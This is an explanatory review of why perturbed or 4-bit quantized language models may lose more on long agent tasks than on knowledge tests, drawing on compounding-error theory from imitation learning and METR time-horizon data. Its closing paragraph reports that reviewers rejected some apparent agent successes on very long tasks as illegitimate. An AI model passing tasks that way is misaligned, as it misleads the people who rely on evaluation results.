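# Long-horizon agent reliability and static knowledge under model perturbation

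## What is being compared: knowledge tests, long tasks and perturbed models

Long-horizon agent reliability is the degree to which an AI system can complete tasks with many dependent steps. These systems run on large language models, which predict text using billions of stored numbers called weights. A model working as an agent decides what to do next, acts through software tools, receives the result and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it requires. Static knowledge is what a model can answer in one reply, with no further interaction. Developers usually measure it with factual and multiple-choice tests, which are quick and cheap to run.

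Suppose a developer tests a model as its maker released it and is satisfied. To save memory, the developer then decides to ship a copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and gives the copy a knowledge test as a last check. It scores almost the same as the original, as 4-bit copies usually do. The test resembles the copy's actual use if the product answers one-off questions, but is it also enough if the copy will work as an agent?

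Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, notes that people almost never run small downloadable models at full precision. A model that needs 14 to 22 gigabytes at 16 bits usually reaches them in a 4-bit or 3-bit version. Prejzner's hypothesis was a developer's worry that a 4-bit model might look acceptable on a standard benchmark while already failing as an agent, but the study measured only agent performance and so left the hypothesis untested. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, reports in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that its model performed inconsistently depending on which vendor served it. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the company's later checks for vendors, which include a mathematics exam with very long answers to catch "quantization degradation that short benchmarks hide".

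### From one token to a long task

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model then either picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation.

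Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a score of 9.0 to "Canberra", 7.0 to "Sydney" and far less to every other token, which gives probabilities of about 88% and 12% for the two cities. Suppose a small change to the weights moves those scores to 8.6 and 7.3. Always picking the top token still produces "Canberra", so a test that checks only the top token shows no change, but random sampling would now produce "Sydney" about one time in five instead of one in eight. Where two scores are nearly tied, a shift of the same size can change the top token.

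An agent repeats this process inside a larger loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates tokens that form either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

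Each new prompt begins with the previous one, so a wrong assumption the model wrote at step 3 is still in its input at step 30, unless the program has condensed the history to save space. But the loop also brings in outside evidence. A coding agent can write a faulty program, run it, read the error message and fix the fault, which is why *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes a wrong first attempt from a failed task.

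An agent that keeps making and repairing mistakes takes more steps than the task requires, so the length of its run depends partly on its errors. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the decisions a task requires from the length of the actual run. Horizon refers to the decisions the task requires.

### How rounding to 4 bits works

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. The simplest recipe, round-to-nearest, takes a group of weights and spaces the available levels evenly between the smallest and the largest. In the notation of Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, with b bits and a group of weights x,

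scale = (max(x) − min(x)) / (2^b − 1), and code = round((x − min(x)) / scale).

For a group of four weights, −0.30, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.45, the range is 0.75 and the 4-bit scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. The second weight is 0.18 above the minimum, or 3.6 steps, which rounds to a code of 4. When the model runs, the program converts that code back to −0.30 + 4 × 0.05 = −0.10.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Value after 4-bit rounding | Value after 2-bit rounding |
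|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At 4 bits, rounding moves each weight in the group by at most half a step, or 0.025. At 2 bits, only four levels remain, and the two middle weights, which had opposite signs, become the same number. Real groups are larger (Kurtić and colleagues use 128 weights), and one outlier widens the steps for all the other weights.

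Better recipes are designed to place the errors where they do little harm. GPTQ rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. AWQ is based on the observation, summarised in *DeepEdu-F* (2026), that a small fraction of weights has an outsized effect on the output. It rescales these weights so that rounding damages them less. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) explains that GGUF is a file format that stores weights rounded block by block for use by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The KV cache is the model's working memory for the text it has already processed.

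That cache grows with the length of the text, and operators can round its contents too. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes this practice in Alibaba's serving software. Two copies labeled "4-bit" may therefore differ in whether their cache is rounded, which matters for agents. A short question puts little in the cache, whereas a long run reads from it constantly, so a knowledge test is a poor way to detect damage from this rounding.

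Some 4-bit models are originals rather than perturbed copies of better models. For example, *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that Moonshot AI tuned Kimi K2 Thinking at 4-bit precision during training.

### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is any change to a model's weights, stored values or inputs that is not intended to change its behaviour. The four kinds are weight noise, hardware faults, distribution shift and quantization, which is the only one developers choose.

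Weight noise is an experimental method in which researchers add random numbers to a model's weights and observe what fails. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, scale the noise to each weight matrix, with strengths from about 2% to 46% of the matrix's own spread. Noise lets researchers control the amount of damage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't*, a 2026 comparison of damaged models with aphasic patients, prefers noise because the damage increases smoothly with the amount added, while setting internal signals to zero tends to break the model completely. Deployed models don't have noise deliberately added to their weights, so applying these results to deployment requires further argument.

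Hardware faults are flipped bits. Cosmic radiation, low operating voltage and ever smaller transistors can cause them, and *PHOENIX* (2026) lists the possible outcomes: no effect, a crash, or silent data corruption, in which the program continues unnoticed with wrong numbers. To imitate these faults, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flip two bits in one randomly chosen weight, because the error correction in modern graphics processors can repair a single flipped bit. The weight stays damaged for the whole run, so the model uses it at every step.

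Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, whereas a fault changes only one weight, by an amount that depends on which bit flips and can be enormous. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) mentions flips that turn a value into infinity or NaN (not a number), which then spreads through the model's layers. An average over many random faults can therefore combine many harmless cases with a few catastrophic ones.

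Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it encounters in use, such as unfamiliar tools or customers who write in fragments when the training examples had full sentences. The model's weights stay the same. An agent can also cause a shift by making a mistake, since its history may then no longer resemble the mostly competent histories it learned from.

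Wrong sampling settings, which control how a model randomly picks tokens, can also make it look damaged. When users reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, the Kimi team traced a significant portion of the cases to such settings. A fair comparison between an original model and its perturbed copy must use the same settings for both.

### What "degrades faster" can mean

The statement that long tasks degrade faster than knowledge has at least three readings. It may refer to the onset of damage, meaning the smallest perturbation that causes a measurable drop. It may refer to the percentage points lost at a given perturbation, or to the relative loss, which is the share of the original score that disappears. An invented example shows how they come apart:

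| | Original | Mild noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, 10,000 questions | 80% | 78% | 60% |
| Agent task, 100 runs | 20% | 18% | 10% |

Under strong noise, the knowledge score falls by 20 points, a quarter of its right answers, and the agent score falls by 10 points, half of its successes. Knowledge therefore degrades faster in points but more slowly in relative terms. Both scores start to fall at the same noise level, dropping by 2 points under mild noise. A drop of that size is easy to distinguish from chance variation with 10,000 questions but not with 100 runs, so knowledge would appear to fail first only because its test is larger.

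Real measurements follow the same pattern. Prejzner ran three models through 67 tool-use tasks at six levels of precision, and all three had the same onset of collapse, between 3 bits and 2. An 11-billion-parameter model fell from 71.6% to 4.5%, a loss of 67 points, and a weaker 8-billion-parameter model fell from 22.4% to 1.5%, a loss of 21 points, but both lost about 93% of their original scores.

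Guessing also distorts the comparison. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, so it can lose only the points above that level. Wang and Bagci subtract this floor before they compute relative losses, which can reverse a ranking. In one earlier study, where the disturbance was a longer input, a small model lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 20.3 on MMLU, a broad four-option exam. After the correction, the model had lost 48% of its usable score on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU. In nine of the 13 published rankings that Wang and Bagci could recompute, the gap between tasks shrank, disappeared or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format. This is a good reason to distrust raw-score comparisons between multiple-choice exams and agent benchmarks.

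### One wrong answer and one wrong step

The two kinds of test also differ in how mistakes affect the score. A knowledge test's score is an average over its questions, and a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the others. A long task usually counts as a success only if every essential step was right.

A perturbation can lower an agent's success rate far more than its knowledge score, even when it affects each step and each question equally. Suppose it lowers the chance of getting either one right from 99% to 97%. The knowledge score falls by 2 points. If a task has 20 essential steps, mistakes are independent and the agent cannot repair them, the agent's success rate falls from 0.99^20, about 82%, to 0.97^20, about 54%. The knowledge score would show the same drop if the questions were grouped into batches of 20 and a batch counted only when all 20 answers were correct.

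In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A score that requires every token of an answer to be right can jump while accuracy on single tokens rises gradually, and the jump disappears under a score that gives credit for each token. They were writing about models that improve, but the same arithmetic applies to models that get worse, so a small loss of accuracy on single tokens can cause a large drop in the stricter score.

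Scoring can also favour the agent. Many benchmarks let an agent fail some tool calls and try again, so an unchanged final score does not prove that the perturbation left individual steps as reliable as before.

### Three claims behind one sentence

"Long tasks are more fragile" can therefore stand for three separate claims about the world.

The most modest hypothesis is that long tasks fail more often only because they have more steps that can go wrong, and that perturbation harms a single step no more than a single factual answer. Even then, the developer's check may miss a drop that matters. A drop from 99% to 98.5% is hard to detect on a test of 1,000 questions, but over 100 steps with no errors corrected, it lowers the success rate from about 37% to 22%. A more precise short test would fix this.

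Another claim is that errors make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted wrong answers in the history of a long running sum and found that unperturbed models became less accurate on later turns, though recent models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. If the effect holds for perturbed copies, a perturbation causes some mistakes directly, and those mistakes lead to more. A test made of single questions cannot measure these further mistakes, however many questions it has, because earlier errors are not carried into later questions.

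Each agent decision may also be more sensitive than a factual answer, so that the same perturbation changes the choice of a tool or an argument more often. One can check this without long runs by giving the original and the perturbed copy the same history and comparing their next actions. Answer format complicates the comparison with factual answers, because a tool call must be exact down to the brackets, while a multiple-choice item may require only a ranking of four options. Wang and Bagci criticize earlier studies for varying the damage, the task and the scoring rule all at once.

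These claims can all be true of the same agent, and comparing overall scores will not separate them. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit copies lost 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow generation but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. These figures are averages over whole tasks, and any of the three claims could have produced them, so the larger loss on real-world applications is not necessarily an effect of a longer horizon.

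## Compounding error in imitation learning

A mathematical theory from robotics already describes how early errors make later errors more likely. In imitation learning, a system called the learner learns a task by copying demonstrations from an expert, such as a human driver. Each follows a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. A state is everything the decision can depend on, such as the current camera image. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the expert's states and actions, then trains the learner to predict the action from the state, much as a program is trained to label photographs.

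*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a controller that learned to steer in a racing video game by imitating a human player. It predicted the human's steering about as well on new images as on its training images, yet it failed three or four times per lap, and more data did not help. A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road, where the images look unlike most of the training data. This makes another error more likely, and the car drifts further. In image classification, by contrast, mislabelling one photograph does not affect which photograph the classifier receives next.

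### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how bad compounding error can get, and *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) gives a short line-by-line proof. Let H be the horizon, and let each step have a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is a completely wrong step. In states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε per step.

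Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still in states the expert visits, where its error rate is ε. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε, so the chance of a mistake by step t is at most tε. After that, the learner may be in states that no demonstration covered, and ε carries no information about those. Ross and Bagnell assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every step from the first mistake on. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε, and over the whole run it is at most

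ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH².

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, isolated mistakes would total 0.1 on average over a 100-step run, while the sum above allows about 5. Over 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and about 20, so doubling the length doubles the first and roughly quadruples the second.

The looser form, εH², also covers error rates that vary from step to step, with ε as their average. Errors do the most damage when they are all concentrated at the start, because a mistake there affects the most remaining steps. Ross and Bagnell's example of a tight case has this arrangement, using three states. The run begins in state 0, where the expert's action leads to state 1, and the expert stays there until the end. The wrong action leads to state 2, which the expert never visits. The learner takes the wrong action in state 0 with probability εH, acts perfectly in state 1, and always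 acts wrongly in state 2, where it remains.

With H = 100 steps and ε = 0.1%, one run in ten goes wrong at the first step and stays wrong until the end. Averaged over the expert's 100 states, the error rate is only 0.1%, so a test on the expert's runs would show 99.9% agreement. The expected number of wrong steps per run is still 10% of 100, or 10, which equals εH². An agent that opened the wrong project folder in one run out of ten and worked there until the end would behave similarly.

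Brantley, Sun and Henaff simulated the three-state example 500 times in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (2020), with horizons of up to 500 steps. Behaviour cloning did well on average, but some trials ended with very high regret (how much worse the learner did than the expert), especially when the learner had few demonstrations.

Quadratic growth also cannot last, since a run of H steps contains at most H wrong steps. Sokolov works through an older example by Kääriäinen in which a program must output the same label repeatedly. The program copies its previous output but switches to the other label with probability ε. At ε = 1%, the expected number of wrong labels is about 0.5 in a sequence of 10 and 1.9 in a sequence of 20, close to a fourfold increase. In a sequence of 1,000 it is about 475, whereas continued quadratic growth would have given 5,000. By then the output is wrong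 about half the time, so the total grows only in proportion to length.

### DAgger and the cost of one mistake

In behaviour cloning, ε describes the learner's accuracy in states the expert visits, but the learner has to act in the states it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) addresses this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). After a first round of behaviour cloning, the learner drives and the program records every state it reaches. The expert labels each of those states with the right action, the learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats many times. If the learner tends to drift toward the edge of the road, the next dataset contains pictures of the edge with the correct steering. Bagnell reports that in the racing game, failures quickly fell to nearly zero per lap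 with the same number of examples from the human.

DAgger guarantees that at least one of the policies it produces has an extra cost of at most about uHε, where ε is now the error rate in states the learner itself visits. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. We can explain this bound by starting with a run in which the expert makes every decision and handing the steps over to the learner one by one, beginning with the first. Each handover changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with average probability ε and adds at most u. The H handovers together therefore add at most about uHε.

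A low u therefore means high recoverability. An agent that lists the wrong folder wastes a step or two. If it deletes the only copy of a dataset, every remaining step may be worthless, so u can be as large as H and the bound is back at εH². DAgger therefore gives linear growth only in tasks where good later actions can make up for a bad one. It also needs a learner that can do well in the states its own actions lead to. Bagnell notes that the training problem may become too hard as harder states enter the data, in which case ε is no longer small.

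Bagnell also suggests reading H as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep causing others. A 1,000-step task in which mistakes stop causing others after five steps behaves like a short task in this respect.

A model with only two states, on course and off course, makes the point in numbers. Suppose an original model leaves the course with probability 1% per step and its perturbed copy with probability 2%. Once off course, either returns with probability 50% per step. Departures and returns soon balance, and the share of time off course is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or 2.0%, for the original and 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.50), or 3.8%, for the copy. The runs settle at these values within about ten steps, and length makes no difference after that. Without any way back, the chance of still being on course is the step accuracy multiplied by itself once per step, and it collapses:

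| Chance of being on course | Original, 1% | Perturbed copy, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of return, step 10 | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| 50% chance of return, step 300 | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| No return, step 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| No return, step 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% |
| No return, step 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% |

The same doubling of the error rate lowers the result by about 2 points in one world and 23 points at step 100 in the other. Theories that predict collapse usually assume the second world. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives how the quality of generated text falls with length by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption fits an agent that has emailed the wrong person, but it fits a coding agent much less well if the agent can use a test suite to find and fix its errors.

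A perturbation can also make the copy less likely to recover from a mistake. If its chance of returning to course fell from 50% to 25%, it would spend 7.4% of its time off course instead of 3.8%, even if it made a first mistake no more often.

### Exposure bias in generated text

Language models learn from text by behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. In training, the model always continues a human author's words, but in use it continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

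In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied the bounds above to text and measured where a real model falls between them. The total error over H tokens is Hε if errors don't accumulate and H²ε in the worst case. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each to a length of up to 512 tokens. As a stand-in for the true author, they used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. They compared the model's error on its own text with its error on the real articles.

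The accumulated error grew faster than the length of the text, along a curve that Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. The effect was moderate, however. The total was 61% above what isolated errors would have produced when the model always picked the top token, and 39% above with random sampling. In the worst case, the total could have been hundreds of times larger. Arora and colleagues point out that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, cannot detect this accumulation because it averages the error over human-written contexts.

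Researchers still disagree about whether the effect matters for good text models. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which it hardly affected text, but finds a considerable loss in a model that generates audio. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) also finds a clear effect in a model of stock-market messages, where the gap between generated and real message streams grew 3.1-fold from the first 25 messages to the last 25 of a 500-message run. These models generated single streams of output without receiving tool results, so they lacked chances to correct themselves that an agent has.

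### When length stops mattering

Ross and Bagnell take ε as given. In practice it depends on how much data the learner had, and longer demonstrations contain more data. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that, under certain conditions, this cancels the effect of length completely. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem. Let the learner choose among N possible policies after seeing n complete expert runs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

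D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n,

where D is the Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's, a measure that is zero when both produce every possible run equally often. If the reward for a run lies between 0 and 1, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most D. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most about 6 points. H does not occur in the formula, so this holds for runs of ten steps and of ten thousand.

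The theorem needs four conditions. First, the learner must train with log loss, which rewards it for giving high probability to the expert's actions. The log probabilities of the actions in a run add up to the log probability of the whole run, so training on single steps also fits complete runs. Second, one of the N policies must be the expert's own (realizability). Third, the learner must use the same parameters at every step, since a separate set for each step would make ln N grow with H. Fourth, the reward must be normalised so that a whole run earns at most 1, regardless of its length. If each step can earn up to 1, the bound regains a factor of H, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) quotes the results in that form.

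All of this is consistent with the three-state example. In that example, ε stays fixed as H grows only if the learner's error at the first step grows as εH. But a learner with n demonstrations has seen the first step n times, however long the runs are, and can usually get it right. Foster, Block and Misra also tested the prediction by training learners to imitate experts in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and in an Atari video game. Regret did not grow with the horizon, and in the Atari game it fell slightly.

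Realizability is the condition most likely to fail. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that a self-driving car's sensors differ from a human driver's eyes. The car may therefore be unable to copy the driver perfectly, however much data it trains on. This is called misspecification, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the number of steps, H, then matters again. Suppose the learner's best available policy has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, which limits its shortfall to 1 point. In some cases, log-loss training still settles on a policy whose squared distance is about H times larger. At 1,000 steps, that squared distance is 0.1, and the limit on the shortfall rises to roughly 30 points, ignoring constants.

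They also prove that any method that fits a policy by adding up per-step losses must, in some cases, amplify the squared distance in proportion to H. This theorem is weaker than it sounds because, in the case they construct, the best policy's squared distance is only 2 to the power −H. At 20 steps that is about one in a million, which is still negligible when multiplied by H. They acknowledge this caveat. A different estimator avoids the growth in principle, but it needs too much computation to be practical. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) argues that the growth is tied to measuring error in Hellinger distance, which is not the quantity that log-loss training minimises.

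Experiments fit the theory better than the barrier theorem alone would suggest. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the expert could see the full state of a simulated task and the learner could see only part of it. Behaviour cloning got markedly worse as the task got longer, while DAgger declined less. Foster, Block and Misra had found that length had little effect in similar tasks where the learner could match the expert, so the mismatch between expert and learner is a more likely cause than a shortage of data.

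Compounding error can be worse for robots, whose actions are often real numbers, such as the force on a joint. A learner practically never matches such actions exactly, so ε as defined above is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that damp small disturbances by themselves. The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look the same to the learner, although the policy that stabilises one destabilises the other. The result applies to learners with smooth, simple policies. Predicting several actions at once, using policies with more complex randomness, or collecting more varied demonstrations can avoid the exponential growth. The result does not carry over to software agents built on language models, because they choose from a finite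 list of tokens, where error grows at most polynomially.

### From expert and learner to original and copy

To apply the theory to perturbation, we can treat the original model as the expert, its runs as the demonstrations, and the perturbed copy as the learner. The question is then how far the copy's success rate can differ from the original's.

At a given point in a run, the two models may assign different probabilities to the possible actions. Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the probability of "Canberra" fell from 88% to 79%. In that case, d is just under 10 percentage points if the program samples at random and zero if it always picks the top token.

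Now run both models side by side on the same task, and use the same random draws for both so that their actions agree as often as possible. As long as they have agreed, their histories are identical, and the history is one that the original produced. The chance that they first part ways at step t is therefore at most d(t), the average distance at step t over the original's own runs. Two runs that never part ways have the same outcome. It follows that

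|success rate of original − success rate of copy| ≤ d(1) + d(2) + … + d(H).

This is the first half of Ross and Bagnell's proof. The second half, which made the bound quadratic, does not apply here because a run can fail only once. The number of wrong steps may still grow quadratically.

The bound makes it possible to use short comparisons to limit how much two models' success rates can differ on long runs. These comparisons measure how much the models' next actions differ on recorded histories from the original model's runs. If the average difference is 0.01% per action, the success rates over 100 actions differ by at most 1 percentage point. Knowledge questions cannot replace the recorded histories, because the average must be taken over situations that occur in the agent's work.

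It also takes a lot of data. Being 95% confident that a copy which always picks the top option differs on fewer than 0.01% of actions requires about 30,000 independent comparisons without a single difference. At a difference rate of 1% per action, the bound reaches 100 percentage points after 100 actions and no longer excludes anything. Counting tokens instead of actions makes this worse, because 100 actions of 50 tokens each give 5,000 chances to differ.

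The copy can still succeed when the sum is large, because it may have chosen another command that works just as well, or made a mistake and repaired it. Unlike an optimal expert, the original takes some wrong actions, and a perturbation can replace one of these with a right one. The inequality therefore limits the size of the gap but does not determine its direction.

The theorem of Foster, Block and Misra doesn't apply to a copy made by rounding the original model's weights. In their setting, the learner's error per step shrinks as runs get longer, because longer runs provide more training data. The rounded copy has had no training to match the original, so rounding alone determines the difference per step, however long the task. The copy resembles a misspecified learner insofar as 4-bit weights may be unable to reproduce the original exactly. But the amplification that Rohatgi and colleagues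 prove arises from training, so it doesn't apply either unless a developer trains the copy afterwards.

The mechanism does carry over to models with low-bit weights. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes how, once rounding changes one token, every later prediction starts from different text, and the effects of rounding combine with those of the unfamiliar context. This can happen even if the changed token isn't wrong. If the paper's argument is right, answers should become more repetitive and harder to end as generation goes on.

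We can measure whether errors compound in a particular copy. *DistillLens* (2026), which trains small models to imitate large ones, compares the small model's divergence from the large one on text the large model wrote and on text the small model wrote. The same comparison works for an original model and its perturbed copy. Suppose the copy's divergence from the original adds up to 0.20 over a passage the original wrote and to 0.30 over a passage of the same length that the copy wrote. The extra 50% comes from the copy continuing its own earlier text. If there is no extra divergence, the damage grows with length only because there are more steps.

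### Training on the model's own runs

Most current agents learn through reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning. After learning from text, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. As in DAgger, the model trains on states it reaches through its own actions, including its mistakes, but it receives a reward instead of the right action from an expert. Brantley and colleagues remark that the mismatch between training and use matters less in this setting because the reward signal can correct it.

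In the two-state model, such training could lower the chance of leaving the course and raise the chance of returning to it. To return, the model has to act well despite the mistakes that remain in the transcript. Such training may partly explain why planted errors hardly affected the recent reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested, though their experiment did not isolate the cause.

All of that training used the original model's weights. A copy rounded afterwards may make mistakes that the original rarely made, and so reach states that were rare in the original's training. It also has to recover with perturbed weights. Theory does not settle whether rounding harms the ability to recover more or less than the ability to avoid mistakes, and in the two-state model, the effect on recovery can matter more than the error rate.

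*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* proposes a remedy close to DAgger. The low-bit copy generates text and the original model supplies target probabilities for each next token, so the copy learns to match the original in contexts produced by the copy's own output. A developer who only rounds the weights skips this training and has no guarantee beyond the sum of per-step differences.

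## From step accuracy to success on long tasks

The simplest argument that long tasks are fragile needs only one number, the agent's step accuracy p. This is the probability that the next step is correct, given that the run is still on course. The argument assumes that p is the same at every step, that steps are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. A task with H steps then succeeds with probability

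p × p × … × p = p^H.

Suppose a perturbation lowers p from 99% to 98%.

| Steps | Original, p = 99% | Perturbed copy, p = 98% | Gap in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 15 | 18% |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 23 | 64% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 5 | 95% |

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. This probability is one half when H = ln(0.5) / ln(p). When p falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the task length that the agent completes half the time falls from about 69 steps to 34.

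The gap in percentage points peaks near 69 steps and then shrinks, while the relative loss keeps growing. The copy makes twice as many errors per step, so its step accuracy of 0.98 is almost exactly the square of the original's 0.99, and its success rate on a whole task is close to the square of the original's. If the original succeeds with probability S, the gap is about S − S², which peaks at 25 points when S is one half. The relative loss is about 1 − S, which approaches 100% as S approaches zero. A benchmark of 300-step tasks would show a difference of only 5 points, because the original nearly always fails too.

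The formula also implies that a small relative increase in the error rate does limited damage. If errors become 10% more frequent, for example because p falls from 99% to 98.9%, the success rate drops by at most about 3.5 percentage points at any horizon. The damage depends on the ratio of the error rates before and after the perturbation. A fall from 99.9% to 99.8%, which is hard to see on a short test, doubles the error rate and halves the task length the model completes half the time, from 693 steps to 346. Sinha and colleagues use the same relation to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

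### Half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each task in its test suite by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original study in 2025 found that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a version of the power formula explains these results fairly well. This version treats each minute of human work as a step and uses the hazard, the probability that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed before. If the hazard is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length and the 50% time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

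If the hazard is constant, the 80% time horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise. The human results fit less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give about 6% success at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

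In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task proceeds if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

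The difference matters most where users need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon at 52 seconds, while k = 0.6 puts it at about 3 seconds. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. For this reason, Ord calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

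### Human time and steps

The time a person needs for a task is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent will take. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran 10 open models on 396 tasks in three domains, for 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by the time a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. From the shortest group to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

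They explain that a document task can take a person 45 to 60 minutes but require only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person equally long requires 15 to 25. An agent can process a long spreadsheet with one short program, so that task has a short horizon even though a person would need an hour.

Khanal and colleagues also report that success fell faster than the power formula predicts. They treat tasks in the 30-to-120-minute group as four times as long as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.76^4, or 33%, for the longer ones, but the model solved 22%. DeepSeek V3, a stronger model in their data, did better than predicted. It solved 93% of the short tasks, which gives a prediction of 74% for the longer ones, and it solved 85%. The test also depends on the factor of four, which is a guess.

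METR's tasks show a similar mismatch. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

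METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged test suite as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. In October 2026, METR still listed several newer models without a horizon.

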